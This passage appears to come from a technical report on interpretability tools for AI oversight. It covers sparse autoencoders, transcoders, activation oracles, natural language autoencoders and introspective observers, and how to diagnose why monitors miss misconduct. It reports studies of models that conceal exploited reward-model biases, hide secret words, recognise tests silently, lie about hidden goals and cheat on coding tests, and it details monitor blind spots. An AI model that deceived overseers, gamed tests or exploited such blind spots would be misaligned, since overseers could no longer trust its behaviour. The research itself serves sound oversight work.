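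A transcoder applies the same idea to a calculation. It reads the input to the MLP, the part of a layer that follows attention, and uses sparse features to predict the MLP's output. Swapping transcoders in for all the MLPs gives a replacement model, in which an analyst can trace how features in early layers contribute to later features and to the answer. A diagram of these contributions is called an attribution graph. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) built a replacement for an 18-layer model with 10 million features, about 88 of them active per token. It chose the same next token as the original on 50% of the prompts in a test set that excluded the easiest ones.

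### What the fidelity scores leave out

The most common score is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU):

FVU = average of ‖h − ĥ‖² / average of ‖h − mean of h‖²

The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) divides the squared reconstruction error by the variance of the activations. An FVU of 5% is the same as "95% of variance explained".

Loss recovered measures the effect on the model's predictions. Loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct next token, so lower is better. The researcher measures it with the original activation, with the reconstruction in its place, and with zeros in its place:

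loss recovered = (loss with zeros − loss with reconstruction) / (loss with zeros − original loss)

If the loss is 11 with zeros, 3.4 with the reconstruction and 3 with the original, the score is 7.6 / 8 = 95%. The score is this high largely because zeros do so much damage. The reconstruction still raises the loss from 3 to 3.4, which means that the typical probability of the correct token falls by a third.

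Both scores are averages over ordinary text. If a cheating signal appears on one token in 10,000, an autoencoder could drop it without noticeably changing either score. *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?* (Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal, 2026) uses the change in loss to certify that a reconstruction preserves a model's predictions, and explicitly excludes what individual features mean or cause.

A low FVU also doesn't show which information survived. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (Deshpande, 2026) proves this with activations made of two numbers. One reconstruction distorts only the first number, and another distorts only the second by the same amount. They have the same error and equally short feature lists, but each preserves a property that the other damages. The features can also be wrong even when the reconstruction is good. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested autoencoders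 on artificial data with known features and found that they explained 71% of the variance but recovered only 9% of the true features.

### One large direction can hide the rest of the error

Delisle and Tan identified a more specific flaw in FVU. In the middle layers of the ten models they studied, between 70% and 99.9% of the variance lay along a single direction. This direction comes from a few numbers that become very large on certain tokens, often the first, and that can be nearly the same whatever the text. An autoencoder can get a much lower FVU just by rebuilding this direction, which it can do almost perfectly.

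If w is the direction's share of the variance, the reported error is a weighted average:

FVU = w × (FVU along the direction) + (1 − w) × (FVU in the rest)

Suppose the direction holds 90% of the variance and the error along it is close to zero. If the reported FVU is 5%, the FVU outside the direction is about 0.05 / 0.10, or 50%. A record scored as "95% explained" is then missing half of the variation that might distinguish one text from another. The difference was proportionally much larger for Qwen-2.5-7B, where the autoencoders explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside the direction unexplained.

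Published autoencoders differ in how much this affects them. Delisle and Tan calculated the error outside the largest direction as a multiple of the reported error. The median was 1.02–1.05 for Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and OpenAI's autoencoders for GPT-2, but 2.1 for Gemma Scope 2 and 98.8 for Qwen Scope. Qwen Scope's developers had left out extreme activations during training. When Delisle and Tan also left out about the most extreme 0.8%, the multiple fell to about 1.03 at the layers they tested. A score therefore means little unless the researcher also reports which tokens it covers and the error outside the largest direction.

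The same direction can mislead an analyst about which features matter. Analysts often rank features by removing each one and measuring how much worse the model's predictions get. In five of the models, an average of 43.5 to 48 of the top 50 features did not reappear when Delisle and Tan retrained the autoencoder from a different random start, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 features picked at random. An analyst who built an explanation on the top features would mostly be interpreting features that depend on the random start.

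One repair is to subtract the direction before training the autoencoder and add it back to the reconstruction afterwards. After this change, 73% or more of the top features reappeared in the affected models. The error in the rest fell by 34% for Qwen-2.5-7B but by less than 5% for the other models, so the repair did not recover most of the missing information.

### Matching the output by a different route

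A replacement model can have a low error and still work differently from the original. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025), an informal note from Anthropic, shows this with a layer that computes the absolute value of each input number. The layer handles each number separately, using ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. A transcoder trained on random inputs learned almost exactly this solution.

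Olah then made about 5% of the training examples identical, with 1 for the first three numbers and 0 for the others. Transcoder training penalises active features, so using one feature for this example incurs a smaller penalty than using three. The transcoder learned a feature that recognises the whole example and outputs its answer, although nothing in the original layer does that.

Suppose the new feature adds ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2) to each of the first three outputs. On the repeated example it gives (1, 1, 1), which is correct. If x₁ drops to 0.5, the original layer gives (0.5, 1, 1), but this feature gives (0.5, 0.5, 0.5). An analyst studying the repeated example would wrongly conclude that the second output depends on the first input.

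Olah largely removed the memorised feature by also training the transcoder to match how the layer's outputs respond to small changes in its inputs. Olah describes the note's results as very preliminary, but later work found a similar mismatch in real models. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) found that transcoders matched the original layer's responses mainly through features that closely copy one of its neurons. The other features matched poorly and varied more between training runs. Shabalin and Piotrowski also built a replacement from the layer's most active neurons and a small trained correction. It reproduced the model's predictions better than transcoders did but had a worse FVU, so the two kinds of score can rank the same replacements in opposite orders.

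When an analyst doesn't find a circuit in a replacement model, the replacement's agreement with the original model's outputs is only weak evidence that the original lacks the circuit too. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports that the replacement for a model with 0.6 billion parameters picked the same top token as the original 98.7% of the time, and concludes that poor decomposition can't explain why one type of circuit was absent. That conclusion is too strong, because a replacement can match the original's outputs without containing its circuits. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows this in a toy model with known logic, where transcoders that write to several layers turned multi-step circuits into sums of one-step circuits.

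### Error nodes and changes to the original model

To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add back whatever the features failed to reconstruct at each layer and token, and keep the original model's attention patterns. The corrected replacement model then produces exactly the same output as the original, however bad its features are, so the match is no evidence that the features are good.

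The corrections appear in the attribution graph as error nodes. They influence later nodes, but the graph shows nothing leading into them and an analyst can't interpret them. They do show how much of the computation the graph is missing. On one representative prompt, an analyst could trace 61% of the influence on the answer back to the prompt's tokens, and the rest started at error nodes. With a simpler design, in which each transcoder writes to only one layer, the analyst could trace 37% back to the tokens.

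In one case, Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a garbled request for a program that searches for passwords, and it refused. The proxy failed to show what had set off the refusal, because almost all the nodes on the garbled words were error nodes.

Error nodes don't reveal every gap, because the graph takes attention patterns as given and doesn't show why the model attended to one word rather than another. When Haiku answered a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph showed it taking the letter B from the correct option, but not how the model identified 1945 as correct. Many of the hint tests in earlier sections also use multiple-choice questions. If a professor's endorsement worked by directing attention to an option, that effect might not appear in the graph. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and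 colleagues (2026) replaced the attention layers with sparse ones as well, though in a chess model.

An attribution graph is thus a hypothesis about the original model, and researchers can test it by changing that model. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, asked Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph suggested that the model went from Dallas to Texas to Austin. The researchers then suppressed the Texas features in Haiku itself and added California features from a similar prompt about Oakland. Haiku answered "Sacramento", which is good evidence that it used an intermediate step for the state.

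The technique holds activations at chosen values up to a certain layer, so direct effects on features before that layer automatically agree with the graph and don't confirm it. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the model's output. When Ameisen and colleagues made the same changes in the original model and the corrected replacement model, the effects one layer later pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction), but the differences grew considerably over later layers. The published cases are also successes, and the method gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of prompts.

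### Training the same probe three times

A successful intervention confirms part of a graph but doesn't explain why an analyst missed something. To find out why, the researcher takes runs with reliable labels and saves the original activation h, the reconstruction ĥ and the leftover h − ĥ for each run. The researcher then trains the same kind of probe from scratch on each of these three, with the same training and test runs and the same shuffled-label controls.

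| Original | Reconstruction | Leftover | If the analyst missed the property |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal | Signal | Either | Method failure: the features carried usable evidence |
| Signal | No signal | Signal | Proxy failure: the autoencoder left the evidence out |
| Signal | No signal | No signal | Proxy failure: splitting the activation made the evidence unreadable to this probe |
| No signal | No signal | No signal | Unclear: try other layers, tokens or kinds of probe |

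Suppose the probe's ranking score is 0.95 on the originals, 0.55 on the reconstructions and 0.93 on the leftovers, and that shuffled labels give scores up to 0.57. The autoencoder has lost the signal, because the score on the reconstructions is no better than shuffled labels can give. If that score were 0.94, the analyst would have had the evidence and missed it. A score of 0.80 would mean that the autoencoder lost part of the signal, so the researcher would have to check whether the reconstruction probe also gets the missed runs wrong.

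A useful control adds random noise to each original activation, matched in size to that activation's reconstruction error, and retrains the probe. If the probe works on the noisy activations but fails on the reconstructions, the autoencoder removed this signal in particular rather than degrading all signals equally.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran the first two parts of this test on requests with harmful intent. A probe trained on the original activations had a nearly perfect ranking score, even on new kinds of jailbreak (prompts meant to get around a model's safeguards). Training the probe on reconstructions instead lowered the score by only 0.002 on familiar prompts but by 0.048 on new ones, so a test on familiar prompts alone would have shown almost no loss.

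They also found that a probe limited to one feature couldn't fit even the training examples, while one using about 20 features could. The reconstruction can therefore preserve evidence that no single feature's label reveals. An analyst who reads labels one at a time will miss this evidence, which is a method failure because combining the features would have detected it.

As with any probe, finding a signal in the reconstruction doesn't show that the model used it. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) tested this in Gemma-2-9B by comparing the 16 features most aligned with a truth probe with the 16 to which the model's true-or-false answer was most sensitive. Only two features were on both lists. With longer lists, removing the shared features changed the answer on 13–27% of statements, compared with about 6% for similar numbers of features found only on the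 probe's list and 1% for random ones. An analyst who used the features most aligned with the probe to explain the model's answer would therefore miss most of the features to which the answer was most sensitive.

When the signal is in the part of the activations that an autoencoder fails to reconstruct, a more specialised autoencoder may recover some of it. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) found that autoencoders trained on clinical text left a smaller error on such text than general-purpose ones, and that this error contained less of the simple linear structure that a probe could use. But the gain may be modest. When Smith and colleagues fine-tuned their autoencoder on chat data, the loss on new jailbreaks shrank only from 0.048 to 0.039. For a property that the developer can already label, a probe on the original activations takes fewer resources and avoids the loss.

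## Testing models that describe activations in words

A verbaliser is a language model that describes another model's activations in words, which are easier to read than a list of sparse features. But the description is a proxy for the activation, which is itself a proxy for the computation. When an overseer reads a description and misses a cheat, the activation may have lacked the evidence, the verbaliser may have left it out, or the overseer may have misjudged it. The verbaliser may also add information from its own training that was never in the activation.

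### Three ways to get words from an activation

The simplest method is patching. Suppose a model has read a sentence about the Eiffel Tower, and a researcher saves its activation at the last token. The researcher runs a second copy of the model on a prompt such as "The name of the city is" and overwrites one of the copy's activations with the saved one. If the copy continues with "Paris", the researcher concludes that the saved activation contained information about the city. Patchscopes and SelfIE work this way, and they need no training when the saved activation comes from the same model it is patched into.

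An activation oracle is a verbaliser that researchers train to answer questions about activations. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, describe the standard recipe, which uses about a million examples that pair saved activations with the desired answers. The oracle's prompt contains one placeholder token for each saved activation, followed by a question. At each placeholder, software changes the oracle's own activation, r, to

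r + s‖r‖ · h/‖h‖

where h is the saved activation, ‖h‖ is its length (the square root of the sum of its squared numbers) and s is a strength, normally 1. If r has length 10 and h has length 200, the software shrinks h to length 10 and adds it to r. The oracle therefore receives the direction of h but not its length.

Training an oracle takes examples with known answers, but a natural language autoencoder needs none, because it learns from whether its descriptions are good enough to rebuild the activation. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues introduced the method at Anthropic in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026). A verbaliser writes a description of up to about 500 tokens, and a second model, the reconstructor, uses only the description to estimate the original activation h as ĥ. Training rewards both models for making ‖h − ĥ‖²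 small. The usual score is the fraction of variance explained, which is one minus the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) used for sparse autoencoders. The versions for Claude models scored 0.6–0.8.

That reward doesn't require readable English, and in early experiments some runs produced garbled text even as the score rose. The researchers avoided this by first training both models on summaries in which Claude imagined what a model would be thinking about while reading a given passage. They acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases.

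### What a verbaliser can score without the activation

An overseer learns nothing new from an accurate description if someone could have written it from the input text. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) call information privileged when it is available from a model's internal state but not from its inputs and outputs. They tested Patchscopes and LIT, an earlier verbaliser of the same type as activation oracles, on a benchmark of simple facts, such as the currency of the United States. For comparison, they gave an ordinary copy of the model the same questions and the original text, but no activations.

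| Average accuracy over six kinds of fact | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|
| LIT, reading activations | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Patchscopes, reading activations | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Same model, reading only the text | 0.64 | 0.68 |

Patchscopes scored lowest even though it got one attempt per layer and needed only one to be correct. On Llama, LIT did better than the text-only model at naming an athlete's sport (0.84 against 0.76) and worse at naming a food's country (0.45 against 0.58). Still, a high score on this benchmark doesn't show that a verbaliser conveys anything beyond the text.

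The same researchers tested whether a verbaliser could succeed by rebuilding the text. They trained a separate model on 8.8 million passages to recover the input from the activations of one layer. They then gave the reconstructions, but not the activations, to an ordinary copy of Llama and asked it the benchmark questions. Llama's average accuracy was again 0.64. This shows that LIT could get its score by rebuilding the text, though it doesn't prove that LIT works that way.

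A third experiment gave the verbaliser and the monitored model different knowledge. The researchers invented people with a country, a favourite food and other attributes, and trained the monitored model on their biographies. When the attributes fitted the stereotypes suggested by the names, LIT named the right country 72% of the time. When the researchers shuffled the attributes before training the model, LIT's accuracy fell to 3%. Its answers then matched the original stereotypes better than the facts the monitored model had learned. With wholly invented names and attributes, both verbalisers scored zero on everything.

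Those zeros may mean that the verbalisers failed to read the invented facts, or that the facts were not readable at the layers the researchers used, even though the monitored model had learned them. In a follow-up with at most ten possible answers per question, a probe averaged only 0.25, which is weak evidence that the facts were readable at those layers.

The reverse test gives clearer evidence. The researchers trained the verbaliser, but not the monitored model, on the invented facts. A verbaliser that only reported what was in the activations should have scored no better than guessing. LIT averaged 0.27 across the six attributes, slightly more than the 0.24 it averaged when both models had been trained on the facts. Patchscopes averaged 0.37, compared with 0.35 when both had been trained on them. The scores therefore depended on the verbaliser's training, and training the monitored model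 on the facts made no visible difference. All of these models had about 8 billion parameters, so larger verbalisers might do better or might just have more knowledge of their own to fall back on.

### An oracle that stops reporting a word

Verbalisers can convey information that isn't in the text. In a common test, researchers train a model to give hints about a secret word, then ask an oracle for the word. The model never writes the word, so the oracle can't find it by reconstructing the text. Torrielli and colleagues tested four oracles on 20 secret words, and all four scored above 5%, the most an oracle could reach without activations.

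Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, used this game to ask whether an oracle gets better at reading a model when it trains on that model's activations. They trained copies of Qwen3-8B to hide one of five words: leaf, moon, wave, flag or book. Some copies learned to give hints and others to refuse. The researchers then trained oracles with the same questions and the same procedure, changing only the model that supplied the activations. These are the results for the copies that gave hints and had trained only on the game:

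| Oracle trained on activations from | Named the exact word | Named it or a close associate |
|---|---|---|
| The original Qwen3-8B | 94% | 99% |
| A model hiding a different word | 71% | 86% |
| A model hiding the same word | 35% | 51% |

The oracle with the most relevant training did worst. Every oracle did worse on the copies that refused, and the gaps between oracles were smaller there, but training on the matching model still gave no reliable advantage.

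The base oracle recovered the word from the same models' activations 94% of the time, which rules out a proxy failure in most of these cases. Its success didn't depend on hints in the reply, because recovery stayed strong when Bersia and Gaintseva forced every model to give neutral replies such as "I understand."

The oracles might have become worse readers in general, but a model that hid both leaf and moon shows otherwise. Each oracle read the same activations from this model, and the researchers measured the average probability it gave to each word when the model had been asked for a hint:

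| Oracle | Probability of "leaf" | Probability of "moon" |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.060 | 0.320 |
| Trained on a model hiding "leaf" | 0.011 | 0.239 |
| Trained on a model hiding "moon" | 0.069 | 0.143 |

Every oracle identified "moon" more easily than "leaf", so each trained oracle should be compared with the base oracle in the same column. Training on "leaf" cut the probability of "leaf" by about four-fifths and that of "moon" by a quarter. Training on "moon" cut the probability of "moon" by more than half and slightly raised that of "leaf". Each trained oracle therefore had a blind spot for the word used in its own training.

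Next, the researchers trained a probe on the oracle's late activations to identify which of the five words the monitored model was hiding. On hint prompts, the probe was right about 93% of the time for the oracles with blind spots and 94% for the base oracle. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. But when they converted the same activations into word scores with the oracle's output step, "leaf" fell from around third place to about 8,800th, and the other four words fell from the top two places to between 97th and 267th.

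The probe alone doesn't show that the information about the word was still present. Its training and test examples came from the same ten fine-tuned models, so it could have learned to recognise each model instead of each word. In the last experiment, Bersia and Gaintseva removed the oracle's special training from six of its 36 layers at a time. Removing it from layers 18–23 raised the probability of the correct word by a factor of 1.5 to 3. Removing it from the first six layers destroyed the oracle's ability to answer, and removing it from the last six did little. The improvement is evidence that the information was still present, because undoing part of the training in the middle layers could not have recovered the word if the information had been gone.

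This failure is unusually easy to locate. The recorded activations contained the evidence and another reader found it, so the fault lay in how the oracle turned what it had read into an answer. The oracle probably learned to ignore the hidden word because the word was present throughout its training but was never the answer to a training question. The study covers only one base model, five words and an artificial secret, and it doesn't identify the exact computation that suppressed the word. Even so, auditors have good reason to try an oracle trained on the original model as well as one trained on the model under suspicion.

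### Anthropic's case for natural language autoencoders

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues argue that unprompted descriptions are especially valuable early in an investigation, when an auditor doesn't yet know what to ask. For example, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The idea that the user's first language was Russian recurred in the descriptions well before the model wrote any Russian. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training data, and they found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the response.

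The researchers checked other descriptions with different methods. In one case, a tool returned 492 for a sum whose answer was 491, and Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 in advance and relied on that answer. An attribution graph, which doesn't use the autoencoder, also showed the early answer outweighing the tool's.

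The researchers also edited descriptions and measured the effect on the model. They told Opus 4.6 in its system prompt that even numbers earned a reward, then asked for an odd number, and it usually gave an even one. They changed "rewarded" to "penalised" in the description of one token, rebuilt activations from both versions and added the difference to the model's activation at that token. The model then gave odd numbers more often than it did after a random change. This is good evidence that the activation's content about reward affected the answer, though the original behaviour was brittle and didn't appear to replicate through Anthropic's public interface. A similar edit changed a planned rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse" about half the time.

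Their most relevant result for oversight concerns models that recognise a test without saying so. The researchers generated descriptions of the model's activations at 50 random tokens in each response and marked the response as aware if any description mentioned an evaluation. More than 5% of responses were marked as aware on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned being evaluated in writing. Only two of 50 ordinary coding transcripts were marked as aware, and both were about designing evaluations. The measure rose and fell as expected when the researchers steered the model's internal representation of being tested, and it tended to fall when they made the prompts more realistic.

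In a blackmail scenario, however, the descriptions showed less awareness of being tested than the model's own writing did. This was partly because only 50 tokens were sampled from a response thousands of tokens long, but even the descriptions for tokens next to the model's written remarks about being tested didn't mention a test. Either the activations at that layer lacked the evidence or the verbaliser left it out. A probe on the same activations could help show which.

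The team also audited a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that other researchers had trained on documents about a fictional Oxford study. The study listed 52 supposed biases in the reward models used for training, and further training taught Haiku to exploit 47 of them and conceal that it was doing so. AI agents with access to the autoencoder found this root cause in some runs without searching the training data. Success depended on the layer, since descriptions from autoencoders trained on a later layer didn't mention reward models. Sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help the agents.

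The researchers built the verbaliser from the altered Haiku, so its weights already held knowledge of the fictional study. They think training drew out what the model knew, which is useful to an auditor wherever it came from. But there is evidence that verbalisers report their own knowledge, so the result is weaker proof that the activations carried the information. One check would be to give the same verbaliser activations from an ordinary Haiku and count how often it still mentioned the study.

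### Invented details and the limits of reconstruction

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that descriptions often contain false claims about the text. One included the false claim that a passage about Korean historical records mentioned a chronicle called the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*. Claims about themes were right more often than claims about names or quotations. Claims that recurred across neighbouring tokens were also more reliable, so the researchers looked for repeated themes in the descriptions.

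These checks work only for claims about the input, which anyone can compare with the text. That comparison can't show whether the model "feels manipulated", which is the sort of claim an overseer most wants to verify.

*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) examined four autoencoders that Anthropic had released for open models. A language-model judge found that between 76% and 93% of the claims in their descriptions were contradicted by the source text or had no support in it. The descriptions were still informative, since another judge that read only a description picked the text's true continuation from ten options at least 96% of the time.

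An activation can carry the model's guess about what comes next, and a correct report of that guess may have no support in the text so far. The 76–93% range is therefore not the rate of false statements about the activations. Some claims are plainly wrong, though. For a sentence that gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, one description listed three other names as his real name.

When Lek and colleagues retrained autoencoders for three open models, unsupported claims and writing defects increased as reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat in Claude models. The difference could come from the models or from the judges, but neither result suggests that better reconstruction makes descriptions more truthful.

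This is probably because a false claim can still help to rebuild an activation. For example, a description that names the wrong Korean chronicle still indicates that the subject is Korean history, which helps the reconstructor. Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue more generally in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that reconstruction tests whether a description is sufficient to identify an activation, not whether the description is true.

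*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested how often a description could be matched to its own activation among 40 candidates. The rate was 95.0%, compared with 2.5% for guessing, and it was 94.9% after the researchers replaced one claim in each description with a false one. The false claims increased the angle between the rebuilt and true activations by 0.06 degrees, while substituting a description of another activation increased it by 23.86 degrees.

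The penalty is so small because the false claim moves the estimate almost at right angles to the existing error. If the existing error has length 1 and the estimate moves 0.05 at a right angle to it, the new error is √(1² + 0.05²) ≈ 1.001. The reward barely changes, so training does little to remove the claim.

A description can therefore score well overall and still contain an important false sentence. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, judges the faithfulness of each claim separately, which suits diagnosis better. Changing the reward also helps somewhat. Lek and colleagues had the reconstructor use the description to remove random noise from the activation, so that a description could be rewarded for ruling out possibilities even when it didn't improve a single best estimate. The share of unsupported or contradicted claims fell from 84% to 72% for Qwen, from 78% to 61%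 for Gemma and from 81% to 73% for Apertus, while the descriptions remained about as useful.

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested whether descriptions could reveal hidden knowledge, a misleading hint or a silent fabrication. Scores on every test improved early in training, but extended training lowered some of them. Developers should therefore use tests like these, rather than the reconstruction score, to decide when to stop training.

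### An observer that shares the model's weights

Oracles and autoencoders usually work from a few activations taken out of context. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) describes an alternative in which the monitored model learns a second role, the observer, to answer questions about its first role, the assistant. The observer reads the conversation with the same weights as the assistant, so it has access to the same internal computation.

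The researchers trained an observer in Qwen3.6-27B on two kinds of question. For the first, the observer predicted, before the assistant replied, what the assistant would do. The researchers sampled five replies to determine the correct answer. For the second, the observer explained a reply that the assistant had written under a hidden instruction, such as to talk like a pirate. A separate training step kept the assistant close to its original behaviour.

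They then tested it on problems outside its training, including sycophancy, lies under pressure and cheating on code. These are the average ranking scores, where guessing gives 0.5:

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Observer in the same model | 0.907 |
| Assistant after general honesty training | 0.864 |
| More capable external model reading the transcript | 0.828 |
| Activation oracle | 0.796 |
| Asking the original assistant | 0.776 |
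| Observers trained in two other models | 0.684 and 0.647 |

The researchers take the last row as evidence that sharing weights helps, since those two larger models had the same training data. It probably does help, but the size of the gap is hard to interpret because both models scored well below an external monitor without that training. The choice of models, or the training itself, may have lowered their scores. The observer's lead over the external monitor also shrank to almost nothing when the methods reasoned before answering (0.823 against 0.822).

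If an observer succeeds where a transcript monitor fails, that doesn't show that the transcript failed as a proxy. The observer has a different record and different training, and it may have learned to predict this assistant's habits without reading any hidden state. The evaluation covered one model with its written reasoning switched off, and the test for cheating on code had only 40 cases.

Training the observer also changed the assistant. When the researchers asked the retrained assistant directly about its behaviour, the score improved from 0.776 to 0.892. A developer who adds an observer therefore has to repeat earlier monitoring tests on the retrained assistant. The researchers advise against using the observer's reports as a training reward, because the assistant could learn to evade the observer.

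### Minimum controls for a verbaliser

As with probes, the baseline that gets only input text needs everything the monitored model had read and written. In the observer study, the external model is this baseline.

The researcher keeps the question fixed and **swaps in an activation from a similar run** with a different correct answer. Suppose an oracle reports cheating in 70 of 100 runs that cheated. If it still reports cheating in 55 when it receives activations from honest runs on the same tasks, most of its reports don't depend on the cheating. The two runs need to match closely. Lek and colleagues pair sentences such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book" so that a description of the general topic can't pass the test.

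**Identical text with different hidden states.** Bersia and Gaintseva forced models that hide different words to give the same neutral reply, so the reply held no clues to the hidden word. For a single model, the hidden-instruction test described for probes also works for verbalisers.

An oracle's confidence is calibrated if the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time, and likewise at other levels. Torrielli and colleagues found that asking an oracle to state its confidence as a number was useless for telling right answers from wrong ones, with ranking scores of 0.40–0.53. Asking the same question 20 times and measuring how often the answers agreed gave scores of 0.72–0.89. When the auditor could list the possible words and have the oracle score each one, the ranking scores were 0.92–0.96.

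Scoring a list also raised accuracy from 22–43% to 53–65%. Most of the wrong free-text answers named none of the 20 words, and many were generic, such as "secret" or "password". The oracles often had the right word available but didn't write it, which is another method failure.

Stricter thresholds leave more cases without an answer. In a similar test in *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026), an oracle's single answers were right 46.6% of the time. Keeping only answers on which at least eight of ten samples agreed raised this to 94.3%, but left an answer for just 19.4% of cases. An oracle can also score well on ranking but miss most lies. In *Telling FIBS* (2026), an oracle had ranking scores of 0.80–1.00 across eight models at separating lies about hidden goals from honest answers. With the threshold set for 2% false alarms, it flagged only 18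 of 282 lies by one of those models.

An oracle's confidence doesn't reveal a blind spot either. When models hiding "leaf" gave hints, the oracle trained on such a model gave its top answer an average probability of 0.86, compared with 0.80 for the base oracle. But it gave "leaf" only 0.28, compared with 0.63 for the base oracle. An auditor who relied on confidence would have trusted the wrong oracle. Bersia and Gaintseva found the fault because they already knew the word.

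## Running a full diagnosis and reporting the result

A full diagnosis starts with the tests that need the least time and access, and each later test covers only the misses that earlier tests left unexplained. Trying another monitor on a saved transcript takes minutes. A probe requires access to the model's activations, and an intervention requires control of the model while it runs.

1. Fix the property and the threshold. Before looking at any misses, the researcher writes down what counts as a case and sets the monitor's threshold on honest runs. Lowering the threshold afterwards would turn some misses into catches without improving the monitor or the record.
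2. Confirm the misses. Besides establishing ground truth from outside the record, the researcher checks that the monitor actually read each run. Davies and Bearman recount that after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI said its trace monitoring would probably have caught the activity had it been running. That was neither a proxy failure nor a method failure.
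3. Swap the monitor and keep the record. If any reader finds the evidence without outside help, the miss is a method failure and needs no further tests.
4. Swap the record and keep the monitor. This applies to misses where no reader found anything.
5. Look inside. If no text record reveals the case, the researcher tries a probe or another reader of activations.
6. Intervene. The researcher changes what the probe detected and checks whether the behaviour changes. An intervention can also test for hidden codes in a trace. Davies and Bearman describe rewording a trace while keeping its apparent meaning. If the model then does worse at its task, the exact wording was probably doing work that a reader can't see.

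*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) gives some idea of how many cases would reach each step. In that study, open models answered questions that contained misleading hints. A monitor that reads only the final answer would miss 55.4% of the cases in which the reasoning acknowledged the hint's influence, and the fourth step would recover many of those. In 11.8% of the cases where a hint had influenced the model, neither the reasoning nor the answer acknowledged it. Those cases would go on to the fifth step, unless a reader found some other clue.

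When the target property is an influence, such as the effect of a patient's sex on a diagnosis, the researcher can compare rates at each step but can't pass a list of misses from one step to the next. The researcher may not even be able to measure a false-alarm rate. Bürger and colleagues don't report one, because a fact that had no effect on the answer under study may still have affected other answers.

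| Other readers, same record | Original monitor, fuller record | Activations | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone finds the evidence | Not needed | Not needed | Method failure |
| Nobody finds it | Catches the case | Not needed | Probable proxy failure: the original record lacked the evidence |
| Nobody finds it | Misses the case, but another reader of the fuller record finds the evidence | Not needed | Probably both: the original record lacked the evidence, and the monitor misreads it when it is there |
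| Nobody finds it | Misses the case, as do other readers | A probe finds a signal that a text classifier can't | Probable proxy failure of every text record |
| Nobody finds it | Misses the case, as do other readers | No signal | Undetermined: the evidence may be absent, or nobody has found a way to read it |
| Readers disagree about whether a passage counts | Any result | Any result | Undetermined until the researcher clarifies the property |

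A set of misses will usually contain several of these diagnoses, so the useful result is a count of each.

### An invented example with 200 cheats

All the numbers in this example are invented. A researcher checks the submitted code and confirms that a coding agent cheated on its tests in 200 runs. A monitor reads the raw traces, with its threshold set to flag 1% of honest runs, and misses 90 of the 200 cheating runs.

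Security experts then read the 90 missed traces, mixed with 90 traces from honest runs on the same tasks. They don't know which traces are which or how many cheats there are, and they have to quote the passage that reveals the cheating. They find such a passage in none of the honest traces and in 54 of the missed ones, which are therefore method failures.

The experts need to see honest traces too, because an honest agent may also write that it could hardcode an answer and then solve the problem properly. Experts who knew that every trace came from a cheating agent might count that remark as evidence. If they had also marked 30% of the honest traces, probably only about 39 of the 54 cheating traces they marked would have contained real evidence.

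Breast-cancer researchers face the same problem when they ask whether a cancer was visible on an earlier scan that radiologists had passed as normal. In a pilot study cited in *The epidemiology, radiology and biological characteristics of interval breast cancers*, reviewers who knew they were looking at missed cancers called more of them visible than blinded reviewers did. Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025), in *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, therefore mixed 90 normal scans in with the missed cancers. The radiologists found visible signs in 37 of the 119 cancers analysed, or 31%.

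In the invented example, 36 misses remain. The researcher applies a probe, already validated on other runs, which flags 24 of them. It also flags 10 of 100 honest runs matched to the cheats by task and length, so its false-alarm rate is 10%. Some of the 24 flags are probably false alarms too. The standard correction, which Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, derive for medical tests, is

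real cases = (flags − false-alarm rate × runs) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

If the probe detects every case in which the activations hold the evidence, the result is (24 − 0.1 × 36) / (1 − 0.1) = 20.4 / 0.9, or about 23. So in about 23 of the 36 runs, the activations held evidence that the experts couldn't find in the trace. The other 13 are undetermined.

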